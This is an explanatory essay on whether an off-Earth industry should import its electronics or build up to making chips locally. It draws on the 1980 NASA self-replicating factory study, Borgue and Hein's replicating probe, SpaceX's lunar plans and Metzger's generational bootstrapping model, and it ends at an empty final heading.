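# Imported electronics or full self-sufficiency: how an industry off Earth could get its chips

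## Why electronics are the last thing a space industry learns to make

Off-Earth industry means mining, refining and manufacturing on the Moon, on asteroids or in orbit, using materials found there. Engineers have worked on plans for it since the 1970s, mainly because launching goods from Earth costs so much. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) gives SpaceX's published price for a Falcon 9 launch as $74 million for up to 5.5 tonnes to a transfer orbit that stops well short of the Moon. That is more than $13 million a tonne for any cargo.

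Paying to ship steel girders from Earth makes no sense, because the raw material is already there. Regolith, the loose soil and broken rock that covers the Moon and many asteroids, is about 13% iron, 7% aluminium and 3% titanium by mass in the dark lunar plains, according to averages in Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the final report of a NASA summer study. A furnace and some moulds provide much of what is needed to make a girder. Chips are harder to make, even though the same soil is about 20% silicon, because they require extreme purification, microscopic patterning and a long series of specialised machines. But each excavator or pump needs only a small mass of chips, so one tonne is enough for a great many machines. Most plans therefore call for making the heavy parts on site and shipping the light, complicated ones.

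SpaceX intends to mine lunar regolith for aluminium, titanium and silicon, build large satellites for AI computing in factories on the Moon, and send them into space with an electromagnetic launcher, as Gerut (2026) reports in *‘Pure insanity’*. The Moon would supply the bulk of each satellite, and chips and other light parts would come from Earth, according to *‘I know this sounds totally nuts’*, The Next Web's account of the company's filing.

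### What closure means

Closure is the share of an industry's own parts that it can make from local materials, measured by mass unless stated otherwise. An industry with full closure needs nothing from outside. Freitas and Gilbreath also describe a complementary measure, the Tukey Ratio, which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything that goes into building a copy of the system. A ratio of zero means full closure.

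Turyshev points out that a factory making 99% of its own mass can still depend completely on the last 1% if that 1% is electronics, seals or catalysts. Measured self-sufficiency also depends on which imports are counted. In his example, a pilot plant makes 100 tonnes of finished product a year and meets all local demand. It imports no finished products, but it still imports about 16 tonnes a year of process inputs and replacement equipment.

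Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same NASA study, separate three things that an industry must close:

- Matter closure is the ability to produce and shape every material the industry consists of. An outpost that casts its own excavator frames but cannot make the rubber seals lacks it.
- Energy closure is the ability to generate the power for all this, in the right form. A factory whose home-made solar cells run the furnaces for the next batch of solar cells has it. One that runs on an imported reactor has it only until the fuel is spent.
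- Information closure is the ability to direct the work. A lunar factory whose robots take their instructions from operators on Earth does not have it.

An AI running on site could provide information closure without any people. But it would need computers, which are among the hardest objects to make out of regolith, so the industry would lack hardware instead of information.

Within matter closure, Freitas and Zachary ask whether an industry can make every part (qualitative closure), make enough of them (quantitative closure) and make them fast enough (throughput closure). Qualitative closure usually fails on chips. Quantitative closure could fail on copper wire, because even if a workshop knows how to draw wire, the soil of the lunar plains holds only about 14 grams of copper per tonne, and a factory full of electric motors needs a lot of copper. Throughput closure could fail even with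 a 3D printer that can print all its own parts. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, assume a large printer of about 300 kilograms and note that commercial machines of the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At the lower speed, the printer needs 3,000 hours, or about four months without a pause, to print its own mass. If printers wear out in three months, they can't replace themselves in time and the industry shrinks.

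Qualitative closure requires a self-copying factory to make every one of its components and every tool that makes those components (Ellery, 2016, *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*). Each tool has parts of its own, which may need further tools. Freitas and Zachary give the condition under which this list of parts stops growing. If making each part adds, on average, *k* new parts to the list, and *k* is 1 or more, the list grows forever and closure is impossible. If *k* is below 1, a starting list of *N* parts grows to a total of *N*/(1 − *k*). A list of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 with *k* at 0.5 and to 20,000 with *k* at 0.95.

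Nobody has measured *k* for a lunar factory, but chip-making clearly raises it. Making a chip requires crystal growers, vacuum pumps, lasers, precision optics and very pure chemicals, hardly any of which has another use on the site, whereas casting a bracket requires a mould and a furnace that the factory already has.

### Vitamin parts

Freitas and Zachary use the term "vitamin parts" for the light, hard-to-make items that a mostly self-made industry still imports, including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain the term in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* by noting that humans reproduce themselves but must get vitamin C from outside, while most other vertebrates make their own. Studies from around 1980 put the vitamin share at 4% to 10% of mass. But those studies covered factories that make one kind of product, and a factory that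 has to make more factories needs many more kinds of parts.

Chips are at the top of everyone's vitamin list, the parts an off-Earth industry would import. Freitas and Merkle quote an argument for this by a writer named Friedman, that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. They put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to 1. The ratio alone is weak evidence, since a steel mill is also far heavier than any one beam it rolls. The more important measure is how long the equipment takes to produce its own weight in chips, which Freitas and Merkle estimate at about 24 days for a machine that finishes one chip a minute. Their arithmetic implies chips that weigh an ounce or more each. With one-gram chips and a one-tonne machine, it would take closer to two years.

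Two years would still be respectable if the outpost needed a tonne of chips, but a young outpost needs perhaps a few kilograms a year. At ten kilograms a year, a ten-tonne chip factory, or fab, would take a thousand years to save its own weight in freight. So the case for importing chips weakens as the industry grows.

### Why growth makes the last percent expensive

Most of these plans begin with a seed, the first set of machines delivered from Earth, which builds the rest of the industry. A generation is one round of machines, built by the round before it. The doubling time is how long the industry takes to double its mass of machines. In the simplest designs, each generation doubles that mass. Freitas and Zachary, for example, assume a 100-ton seed that makes another 100 tons of itself each working year. A generation and a doubling need not coincide, however, and in the scheme of Metzger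 and colleagues the second generation is cruder than the first because local machines make it from poor local alloys.

If closure is *c*, every tonne of new machines needs (1 − *c*) tonnes of imported "vitamin" parts. At 96% closure, that is 40 kilograms per tonne, which cuts freight by a factor of 25. But because this ratio is fixed, imports grow exponentially along with the industry.

Even a small share of imports soon limits growth. Suppose a 100-tonne seed doubles every year with 99% closure, which is better than any of the estimates above. The first doubling needs one tonne from Earth. The tenth adds 51,200 tonnes of machines and needs 512 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues estimate that each kilogram landed near the lunar poles takes about four kilograms in low Earth orbit, so the tenth doubling would require launching about 2,050 tonnes. SpaceX's Falcon rockets deliver about 2,500 tons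 to orbit a year, according to Gerut, and Elon Musk says they carry 80% to 90% of everything the world launches. The eleventh doubling would need about 4,100 tonnes, more than the whole world launches in a year by these figures.

Bigger rockets and better closure delay the limit, but only full closure removes it. Musk's target for the larger Starship is a million tons a year, four hundred times as much, which moves the limit from the tenth doubling to the eighteenth. Going from 99% to 99.9% closure cuts imports tenfold, which allows a little over three more doublings. Metzger and colleagues reach the same result in their model. When they let the lunar industry make everything except computer chips, the mass launched from Earth still rises exponentially, and they expect the chips alone to become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

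All of this assumes that the industry keeps doubling. An industry that stops growing at a useful size needs only replacement electronics, and importing them could remain sensible for a very long time. SpaceX's plan falls between these cases because its satellites carry chips, so its imports would depend on the number of satellites built, even if the factory stopped growing. SpaceX names both AI chips and mass to orbit as limits on computing in space, so the supply of chips on Earth may run short before launch capacity does.

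### What the electronics do

"Electronics" covers devices that have little in common in how they are made, and even semiconductors are not always hard to make. Metzger and colleagues have their first generation of lunar machines make solar cells, which are large semiconductor devices that tolerate flaws, and leave computer chips to the fifth generation.

Motor control is the most widespread use. Every wheel, pump and robot joint needs a circuit that switches current to a motor at the right moment, and a thirty-year-old microcontroller design does this well. Sensors include cameras, thermometers, pressure gauges and the encoders that track the angle of a joint. A camera chip has to be large and nearly free of defects, but its features can be coarse. Power conversion turns the output of solar panels into the voltages that furnaces and motors use. The power transistors that do this have a simple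 layout but must carry heavy currents and block high voltages, so the quality of the crystal matters more than the fineness of the pattern.

The site needs communication equipment to link its machines and perhaps to contact Earth. The seed that Freitas and Zachary describe includes a network of gigahertz radio beacons that mobile robots use to find their position. Radio chips for such frequencies often use compounds like gallium arsenide instead of silicon, but soil on the lunar plains contains only about five grams of gallium per tonne and much less arsenic.

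Running a factory to a fixed plan takes little computing power. Freitas and Zachary estimated that describing their whole seed would take 272 billion bits of memory, about 34 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Running a large AI model, however, takes accelerators, specialised chips such as GPUs that have tens of billions of transistors each. Only a few of the most advanced plants on Earth can make them.

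Whether an outpost could make "its own chips" therefore depends on the kind of chip. Metzger and colleagues concede that the first chips made on the Moon would have far fewer transistors than chips from Earth, but argue that they would be good enough for the machines there. That is believable for motor controllers but not for AI accelerators, at least if the AI is anything like the large models of 2026. An outpost could make all the electronics in its excavators decades before it could make any of the AI processors that direct them.

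### Four answers, and what happens when deliveries stop

The simplest option is to keep importing chips. The 1980 NASA study suggested that shipping the last few percent might well be cheaper than making them, and SpaceX's lunar plan rests on the same judgement. Metzger and colleagues think that imports have to end and that successive generations of machines can gradually build up to a local chip plant.

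Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, would avoid chips altogether and build the controls from simpler devices such as vacuum tubes. He argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) that closure favours simplicity over sophistication, and in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* he presents 3D-printed motors and electronics as the way to a factory that can copy itself. Sceptics doubt that a chip plant can exist without a whole economy of suppliers. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) expresses a milder form of this doubt, attributing much of the complexity of self-replicating probes to their reliance on semiconductors and to the tightly controlled conditions that microfabrication requires.

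While ships keep arriving, these disagreements are largely about cost and timing. If a plan turns out to be wrong about chips, the industry pays for a few more deliveries. A cut-off outpost, meaning an off-Earth industrial site that no longer receives goods from Earth, can't order more. Instead of buying electronics every year, it has to rely on a stockpile of imported parts, delivered once and never replenished.

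Turyshev calculates that such a store lasts (*S* − *S*min)/*D* years, where *S* is the stock, *S*min is the least the site can operate with, and *D* is the net yearly drain. The drain is what the site loses, plus what it commits to growth, minus what it makes locally. In his example, raising the share of water a site recycles from 98% to 99.9% makes a 200-tonne reserve last 137 years instead of just under 7, though it still runs out eventually.

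An outpost makes no chips until it has a chip plant, so breakdowns and growth use up the same stock. Putting spare controllers into new excavators lets the outpost expand sooner but leaves fewer for repairs, which shortens the time it can last. The stock also can't be counted as a single total, because a spare accelerator can't drive a pump. Under Turyshev's rule, the first indispensable item to run out sets the limit for the whole site. An outpost with ten years' worth of accelerators and two years' worth of motor controllers can therefore last two years, plus whatever time it gains by stripping parts from idle machines.

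## The case for importing the last few percent

The classic case for importing electronics came from engineers who had set out to import nothing. The 1980 NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that would build all of itself, with its own electronics plant of an estimated seven tonnes. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much soil the factory would have to dig for each extra percent of self-sufficiency. The last few percent required so much digging that they suggested stopping at 90% to 95% and importing the rest.

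This is a good argument about freight. Whether it is also an argument about chips depends on what exactly they calculated.

### A hundred-tonne seed

The seed in the NASA design lands as a single package and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Robots melt the ground into a floor of basalt slabs. Others, built like front loaders, strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry it to a chemical section, where hydrofluoric acid breaks it down so the plant can separate the elements. A fabrication section casts parts in plaster moulds and trims them with lasers, and an assembly section turns the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells over the whole disc supplies the power.

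Unpacking takes one working year, and after that the factory copies itself once every working year. In Freitas and Gilbreath's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the Moon's two-week nights leave the solar cells dark half the time.

The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo flights could have delivered roughly that much, and partly because machinery is hard to scale down below a certain size. The smallest workable acid plant has a mass of about a tonne, and the seed already carries two of 1.25 tonnes each. The figure also fell within the range of earlier estimates, from 15 tons for a partly self-copying lunar factory to 433 tons for the seed of an interstellar mission. Freitas and Zachary describe all the component figures as crude estimates, meant as a proof of principle.

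The existing closure estimates of 90% to 96% were for factories that did not have to copy themselves, so Freitas and Zachary recalculated closure for one that did, starting from the composition of the soil.

### Digging for rare elements

Their measure is the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil a factory must process to get one kilogram of product. For a single element *n* it is

*R*n = *O*n / (*E*n × *I*n)

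where *O*n is the element's share of the product, *I*n is its share of the soil, and *E*n is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to recover. Freitas and Zachary set *E*n at 0.93 for every element.

A kilogram of soil from the lunar plains yields about 123 grams of iron but only about 13 milligrams of copper. For a one-kilogram machine that is 70% iron, 29% aluminium and 1% copper, the iron takes 5.7 kilograms of soil, the aluminium 4.6 kilograms and the copper 747 kilograms. The same soil can supply all three metals in turn, so the whole machine needs only the 747 kilograms required for copper, its scarcest element.

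At a ratio of 5.7, this factory makes 99% of the machine's mass. To make the last 1%, it has to dig 131 times as much soil, and it throws away nearly all the extra iron and aluminium. It needs that much soil because the first few scoops supply the common elements, and each later scoop adds only a trace of what is still missing.

Freitas and Zachary ran the calculation for three compositions. Two come from records of U.S. consumption, in 1968 (excluding fuels) and from 1972 to 1976. The third is a direct estimate of what the lunar factory contains.

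| Composition | Elements | Soil per kg of product at full closure | Soil per 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 t |
| US consumption, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 t |
| US consumption, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 t |

In all three cases, a ratio between 2 and 14 gives more than 90% closure, so each copy needs at most 1,400 tonnes of soil. For the 84-element mix, going from there to full closure saves less than ten tonnes of freight but requires digging about 297,000 more tonnes of soil, or around 30,000 tonnes for every tonne that doesn't have to come from Earth. It is hard to imagine a launch price that would make this worthwhile.

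By contrast, making the last few percent of the 18-element factory would take at least 3,100 tonnes of extra soil, a little over 300 for each tonne of freight saved. The total of 4,500 tonnes is about 12 tonnes a day over a working year, which one modest excavator could manage. The designers kept the total low by leaving out many elements. They use iron, aluminium, magnesium, titanium, silicon and a dozen or so others, but no copper, and the factory makes its wire by slicing thin aluminium sheet into strips. Freitas and Gilbreath's report estimates that a factory using all 84 elements would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

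So the amount of digging needed to make the last few percent locally depends mostly on how many elements the designer insists on. It also depends on the recovery rate, and the assumed 93% is probably too high for trace elements. If the plant recovered only a tenth of the copper in its soil, the ratio for the example machine would rise from 747 to nearly 7,000. But a designer who sticks to common elements can largely avoid this problem, and then digging is not much of a reason to import anything.

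### Enough silicon is not enough

Judged by extraction ratio alone, chips are easier to make on the Moon than iron girders. A kilogram of pure silicon takes about 5.3 kilograms of lunar soil, while a kilogram of plain iron takes 8.1. The phosphorus and boron that give silicon its electrical properties hardly change the figure, because a chip contains so little of them.

The ratio covers only the supply of atoms, so strictly speaking it is a reason to ship ingots of copper and other scarce metals, not microprocessors. Chips were listed as vitamin parts because they are light and hard to make. Freitas and Zachary treated this as a matter of cost that might change in the longer term.

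The NASA team did try to show that the factory could make its own electronics materials. Its list of 18 elements includes what it thought a chip plant would need, down to the gases for etching. But it gave few details on the difficult steps of chip-making. The team described purifying silicon to 99.9999999% by zone refining, which sweeps impurities to one end of a rod by moving a narrow molten band along it, but said it had not investigated such processes thoroughly. It expected that chemical treatment and electrophoresis, which sorts mineral grains with an electric field, could isolate boron, but left the details open until the Moon's boron deposits were better known.

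To prove rigorously that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have needed a complete inventory, which it estimated would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. It made a plausibility argument instead. It took a generic list of the parts in ordinary machinery, such as bolts, pulleys, gaskets and hoses, and argued that they could be made by plaster casting, metal vapour deposition, fibre extrusion and laser cutting. None of the parts it names is electronic, and the report treats microelectronics separately.

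The famous figure of 90% to 95% is a respectable estimate of how much of a factory's mass can come from lunar soil at a reasonable digging cost. It doesn't measure whether the factory should import its chips, though people quote it in support of doing so. Importing them may still be the right choice.

### A probe that carries its own chips

Forty years after the NASA study, Borgue and Hein (2020) wanted a self-copying spacecraft that engineers could build with existing or nearly existing technology. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, they concluded that it would have to bring its microchips from Earth.

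Their probe has a mass of under 100 kilograms, not counting the parts it stores for its copies. Its robotic arm scoops up material from asteroids. Metal powder from metallic asteroids and an organic binder from carbon-rich ones make a kind of clay, which a five-kilogram printer squeezes into shape. Heat then burns off the binder and fuses the metal, and the arm assembles the finished pieces.

Borgue and Hein propose that the probe build its mechanical structures, brackets and antennas, along with the mechanical parts of the printer and the mining gear. It would bring its computers, sensors, radios, solar cells and laser optics, as well as the cables and circuitry inside its motors. They also list amplifiers among the parts to build, which looks optimistic, since amplifiers normally contain transistors.

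Raw materials play almost no part in this sorting. Borgue and Hein note that asteroids contain silicon, gallium, arsenic and other semiconductor elements, and they accept that the probe could in theory copy every system on board. They decide against this because printers that can make solar cells or electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, which is more than the whole probe, and the probe would have to copy the printer as well. This is a much better reason for importing chips than the extraction ratio, because it concerns the machinery needed to make them.

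Importing parts limits how many copies the probe can make. In their mass budget, it can build 47 kilograms of itself and must bring the other 23, so it replicates 67% of its mass, which they round to 70%. Each copy uses up one 23-kilogram kit, so a probe that leaves Earth with ten kits can make at most ten copies.

Each copy uses one kit of supplied parts, so the number of kits limits the number of copies, no matter how fast the probes work or how they share the job. Suppose the first probe carries 15 kits, 345 kilograms in all. It builds a copy and gives it half of the remaining 14 kits. Each probe then does the same until there are 16 probes and no kits, which is four doublings. Ten doublings would take 1,023 kits, or about 23.5 tonnes, all carried by the first probe, which itself weighs about 70 kilograms. Borgue and Hein begin their paper with the promise of exponential growth, but they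 acknowledge that this version can't sustain it because copying ends when the supplied parts run out.

The same cargo supplies more copies if the probe can make more of its own parts. If the probe could copy 90% of its mass, each kit would weigh seven kilograms and 345 kilograms would be enough for 49 copies. If it could make everything except one kilogram of chips, there could be 345 copies, which is still only about eight doublings. A copy with a frame, an antenna and solar panels but no flight computer wouldn't work, so there can never be more working copies than complete sets of chips.

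The economics are weaker than the 70% figure suggests. Most of the 47 kilograms that the probe can build is the printer and the mining gear, and an ordinary probe needs neither. Borgue and Hein put an ordinary probe at 25 kilograms, and their table lists 23 kilograms of imports for each copy, so building a copy in space saves two kilograms of launch mass. Their estimate that self-copying becomes cheaper to launch after about 17 copies fits imports of 21 kilograms, exactly 30% of the probe. With 23 kilograms, the break-even is closer to 35 copies. Neither figure includes development costs, which would probably be higher for a probe that copies itself.

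Borgue and Hein also kept the probe small because they thought the AI of 2020 could not run a large mining and manufacturing operation by itself. Better AI eases that limit but does not increase the number of chips the probe carries.

### SpaceX's version

SpaceX now has the most ambitious plan of this kind. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest launch date for its first AI satellites. The lunar factories come later. According to SpaceQ, a Canadian space-news site, SpaceX plans to use them to get beyond a terawatt of computing capacity in space.

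The satellites suit this division of labour well. SpaceQ describes a 70-metre span of solar panels and radiators, which are large, flat and repetitive. The Moon would supply these parts. Launching them from there also takes about a twentieth of the energy needed from Earth, according to Jaret Matthews of the rover company Astrolab, whom Gerut interviewed. Earth would supply the chips, as well as components for the electromagnetic launcher.

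Solar cells fall between the bulk goods and the complex ones. The NASA team had its factory make them, while Borgue and Hein import them from Earth as rolls of perovskite cells. Perovskites are crystals that absorb light so strongly that a very thin film is enough. A film half a micrometre thick weighs around two grams per square metre, so the 18 square metres on Borgue and Hein's probe would contain less than 40 grams of it. An outpost could therefore melt regolith into glass sheets and import only the film, one kilogram of which would cover some 500 square metres. The imported share of such a panel's mass would be a small fraction of one percent, far below even the most optimistic figure in the 1980 studies.

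The same approach doesn't work for AI chips, because running them is the satellite's purpose. SpaceX's *IPO Factsheet* describes growing AI computing to "terawatts annually". SpaceX has not said how much the chips for a terawatt would weigh. If a kilowatt of accelerators weighs one kilogram with its circuit boards, a terawatt weighs a million tonnes, the same mass that Musk wants Starship to put into orbit each year. Lighter boards might cut this by a factor of several, but importing only the light parts would still require an enormous amount of freight because so many are needed.

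SpaceQ writes that the chips will "initially" come from Earth, which leaves room for making them on the Moon one day. The company's answer to the chip supply is Terafab, which its filing defines as a chip-making initiative with a long-term goal of a terawatt of computing hardware a year. That definition does not place Terafab on the Moon. Even as a project on Earth, it had only a general framework when Electrek (2026) looked at the filing in May, with no committed money or agreed timeline.

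The whole plan might never happen. Nobody has yet made even the easy 90% on the Moon, and Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that its plans for computing in space and settlements on the Moon rely on unproven technology. Companies are expected to list risks in investor filings, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX privately doubts those plans.

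### While the ships keep coming, and after

As long as deliveries continue, the case for importing is strong. A Falcon 9 can carry about 23 tonnes to low Earth orbit, according to SpaceX, so at the published price of $74 million a launch, a full load costs about $3.2 million a tonne. At that rate, launching a 100-tonne copy of the NASA seed would cost about $320 million. If vitamin parts made up 5% of its mass, launching only those would cost about $16 million. Delivery to the lunar surface would cost at least four times as much in both cases, because each kilogram landed there takes about four in low Earth orbit. A local chip plant would have to compete with the cost of importing the vitamin parts, so every fall in launch prices makes the plant harder to justify, even though it helps lunar industry in general.

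Fast growth is harder to reconcile with imports. In the NASA team's quicker scenario, all the machines work together on each new copy, and output reaches 1.2 million tonnes a year in the tenth working year. If 5% of that mass is imported, the industry needs about 62,000 tonnes of vitamin parts that year, some 25 times what SpaceX's Falcon rockets now carry to orbit annually. Freitas and Gilbreath's report predicts that once a few self-copying factories exist in space, exports from Earth will dwindle and eventually stop. That could happen if the factories had full closure, but not if they kept growing and importing 5% of their mass, an option the same report recommends considering. The two positions are compatible only if the industry stops growing, and the team did suggest letting the factory grow until it met demand and then switching to other products.

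A cutoff of parts from Earth gets much less attention. The NASA report raises the question of whether unfriendly powers on Earth could disrupt a lunar complex but leaves it open. It comes closest to an answer when it discusses star probes that wear out. It suggests that a machine that can no longer copy itself could switch to simpler work, refining and stockpiling materials until people or new machines arrive. A lunar factory without new chips might do the same for as long as its existing controllers lasted. It could keep casting 95 tonnes of frames, pipes and wheels for each new copy, but it couldn't finish the copy.

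Defenders of importing can reasonably reply that the spare parts could be sent early. Vitamin parts are light, so they are cheap to store as well as to ship. Borgue and Hein's probe already carries every kit from the start, but it is a weak example because a third of its mass is imported and the store soon outweighs the probe. A large factory at 95% closure needs a much smaller reserve for its size. Starting from 100 tonnes, it could double three times, to 800 tonnes, on a reserve of 35 tonnes, if nothing broke in the meantime. The fourth doubling would take another 40 tonnes, more than the first three together.

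## The case for building up to local chip-making in generations

If a factory imports 5% of every new machine, its freight grows as fast as the factory does. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013; preprint 2016), Philip Metzger, then a physicist at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and three NASA colleagues proposed shrinking the imported share with each generation of machines until it reaches zero. Their plan starts with about eight tonnes of machines that cannot copy themselves and ends with a generation that makes everything it needs, including chips.

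### A seed too small to copy itself

The 1980 NASA seed was heavy partly because it had to be able to copy itself from the start. Metzger and colleagues drop that requirement. Their first machines only have to build something useful, even if it is worse than the machines themselves.

The first landing carries about 7.7 tonnes, of which roughly 5% is electronics. It includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and a two-tonne power station. Operators on Earth control three humanoid robots that put the parts together.

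This equipment can produce gases, water, ceramics, solar cells and what Metzger and colleagues call "mongrel alloys", mixtures of whatever metals come out of the melt. Parts made from these alloys must be thick to be strong enough, although the Moon's weak gravity helps a little. The second generation is therefore heavier and less efficient than the first. The plan is to start the Moon with something like the machinery of the 1700s and bring it up to the present within a few decades. Metzger and colleagues expect this to go faster than it did on Earth because engineers already know how the machines work, and because Earth can send whatever the Moon can't make yet.

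They also avoid the word "self-replicator", because a self-replicator has to copy every machine it contains and their lunar industry, like a national economy, would not. One laboratory could house all the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and supply chips to every other site. Borgue and Hein's probe had to import its chips partly because each copy would have needed its own chip-making equipment. A 100-tonne chip plant would equal half the mass of a 200-tonne outpost, but only 0.25% of the mass of a 40,000-tonne industry that shared it.

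### What Earth sends in each generation

The crudeness factor in the table is the mass of a machine divided by the mass of its first-generation equivalent.

| Generation | Crudeness factor | What the industry imports | Target for electronics made locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | Whole machines | None |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | Complete electronics boxes | None |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Electronics boxes, alongside a few crude local components | Not stated |
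| 3.0 | 1.5 | Chips | 90% |
| 4.0 | 1 | Chips, including those inside locally built lithography machines | 95% |
| 5.0 | 1 | The last 1% of electronics | 99% |
| 6.0 | 1 | Nothing | 100% |

Generation 2.5 has a fractional number because its machines are no more advanced than those of generation 2.0. They work alongside the older machines and add plastics and rubber for seals and insulation. The carbon for these comes from ice near the lunar poles, so the plan depends on a polar site. Generation 2.5 also includes the first equipment for making electronics, which can produce only simple components such as resistors and capacitors.

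By generation 3.0 the Moon makes its own circuit boards and casings, and Earth sends only the chips. The target can jump to 90% before the industry has made any chips because it is measured by mass. Boards, casings and simple components account for most of the mass of a typical electronics box, though nearly all the difficulty is in the remaining 10%.

Generation 4.0 builds lithography machines and installs imported chips in them. A chip plant needs chips to run, so the first plant relies on these imports to start. Generation 5.0 then makes simple chips locally. Earth likewise sends robots whole at first, then only their cameras, computers, motors and sensors, and finally nothing.

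### How the spreadsheet works

Metzger and colleagues tested the plan in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet balances the mass and energy each generation uses against what it produces, and calculates how many machines it can build for the next. Each generation lasts two years. Solar panels near the poles, where some peaks get sunlight most of the time, power the machines for 70% of each lunar day-night cycle.

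By the paper's figures, eight printers that each make half a kilogram an hour produce 49 tonnes of parts in two years, working about 12,300 hours. A first-generation set of machines has a mass of about 6.9 tonnes without its electronics and robots. A second-generation set has the same machines but a crudeness factor of 2.5, so it takes about 17 tonnes of parts, and the first set can make nearly three second-generation sets. From generation 4.0 the factor is 1, and each set could make seven. The real numbers are lower because the industry also has to make robots and buildings.

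Assembly has to keep up with the printers. The spreadsheet allows four weeks of robot work per machine in the early generations and eight by the end, because the machines become more complicated. At four weeks each, three robots working 70% of the time for two years could assemble about 55 machines, or three sets of 18, which is roughly what the printers can supply.

At full speed, the plan lands 41 tonnes on the Moon and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machines, including up to 100,000 robots. At half speed, it lands only 12 tonnes and ends with 156 tonnes of machines and 60 robots. Half speed is the slowest rate at which the industry meets its survival and growth goals. The industry's mass stays near 100 tonnes for much of the plan, which Metzger and colleagues note is the same size as the 1980 seed.

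The slow version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth because it puts off growth until the industry no longer needs imports. The first landing delivers 7.7 tonnes, and later shipments total little more than four. But the six two-year steps take 12 years, and Metzger and colleagues estimate that the slow version delays the benefits by about eight more years.

Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, gives a larger result for the fast version, with 42 tonnes landed and up to 100,000 tonnes of machines. He describes this as a better than 20,000-to-1 saving in launch mass, but his figures give about 2,400 to 1. The higher tonnage may come from a different run of the model. Tolley (2017), in *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy*, reads a total of nearly 100,000 tonnes from a chart that varies the robots' speed.

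### Growing without local chips

In the model of Metzger and colleagues, launches from Earth keep growing exponentially if the Moon never makes its own chips, and also if it makes no electronics at all.

The mass of chips needed depends heavily on the version of the plan. If 5% of a machine is electronics and 10% of the electronics is chips, the final 40,000 tonnes of machines in the fast version would contain about 200 tonnes of chips. That is five times the total mass the plan launches, and the next generation would need several times more. The 156 tonnes of machines in the slow version would contain about 800 kilograms of chips. Launching those at the current Falcon 9 price, with four tonnes in low Earth orbit for each tonne landed, would cost around $10 million, less than building any chip plant.

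The slow version cuts the launch mass to 12 tonnes but ends with an industry too small to justify its own chip plant on cost. The plant is worth building only if the industry then grows quickly or if deliveries from Earth might stop. Metzger and colleagues suggest that if electronics production on the Moon misses its targets, the industry can grow more slowly to keep imports affordable. That would make their plan much like the one in which Earth supplies chips indefinitely.

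In his 2016 paper, Metzger applies the same reasoning to the 1980 NASA seed. He puts its closure at 80%, lower than the 90% to 95% its designers suggested, so each new 100-tonne factory would need 20 tonnes from Earth. At that rate, growing from 100 tonnes to 40,000 would take about 8,000 tonnes of imports, nearly 200 times what the fast version of his own plan needs. Designing the seed for full closure would make it heavier, because it would need more kinds of machinery from the start. Metzger adds that getting 100 tonnes of untried equipment to work all at once would be overwhelming.

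The launch-cost argument for starting small has weakened since 2012. Metzger and colleagues assumed a price of $10,000 a kilogram to low Earth orbit, so launching the 100-tonne seed would cost $4 billion and launching their 12 tonnes about $0.5 billion. At $3,200 a kilogram, the price today for a full Falcon 9 load, the seed would cost about $1.3 billion to launch and the 12 tonnes about $150 million. Starting small now saves a little over $1 billion in launch costs, compared with $3.5 billion then. Getting everything to work at once is as difficult as it was, and that may now be the better reason to start small.

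### Printers, sunlight and robots

Because each generation builds the next, a small change in productivity compounds. Metzger and colleagues found that printing speed matters most. The growth figures above assume 0.5 kilograms an hour, which is three to five times the speed of commercial printers of the time and which they call a high estimate. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, the first eight printers would make less than ten tonnes of parts in two years, too little for even one crude set. Each generation would have to run for as long as ten years, and six steps of that length would take 60 years.

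Adding printers speeds growth only up to a point, because each new generation has to make those printers too. If an industry were nearly all printers, its growth would depend on how long one printer takes to make its own mass. Metzger and colleagues estimate about three months for a 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time. Their inputs give nearly six months, and almost 15 if the copy has a crudeness factor of 2.5.

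They propose printing moulds and casting the parts in iron or aluminium, with robots grinding and polishing the results. They think casting could easily reach a kilogram an hour. This is plausible for frames and housings, which make up most of the mass, but it does not help make chips.

With less sunlight near the Moon's equator, the machines would run only 40% of the time, cutting each generation's output to 57% of what it would be at the poles. Over six generations, that loss compounds to a factor of nearly 30. In the model, growth also falls, by more than a factor of ten.

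Slow robots increase launch mass, because Earth has to supply the early ones. The total landed mass rises from 41 tonnes to about 83 if assembly takes three times as long, and falls to about 12 if it takes a third as long. With slow robots, the planners could still keep the launch mass down by taking another six to eight years.

Metzger and colleagues take the model's good behaviour over wide parameter ranges as a sign that the plan is robust. That is fair for the parameters they varied, but the success of the chip plant was not one of them.

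### What the plan takes for granted

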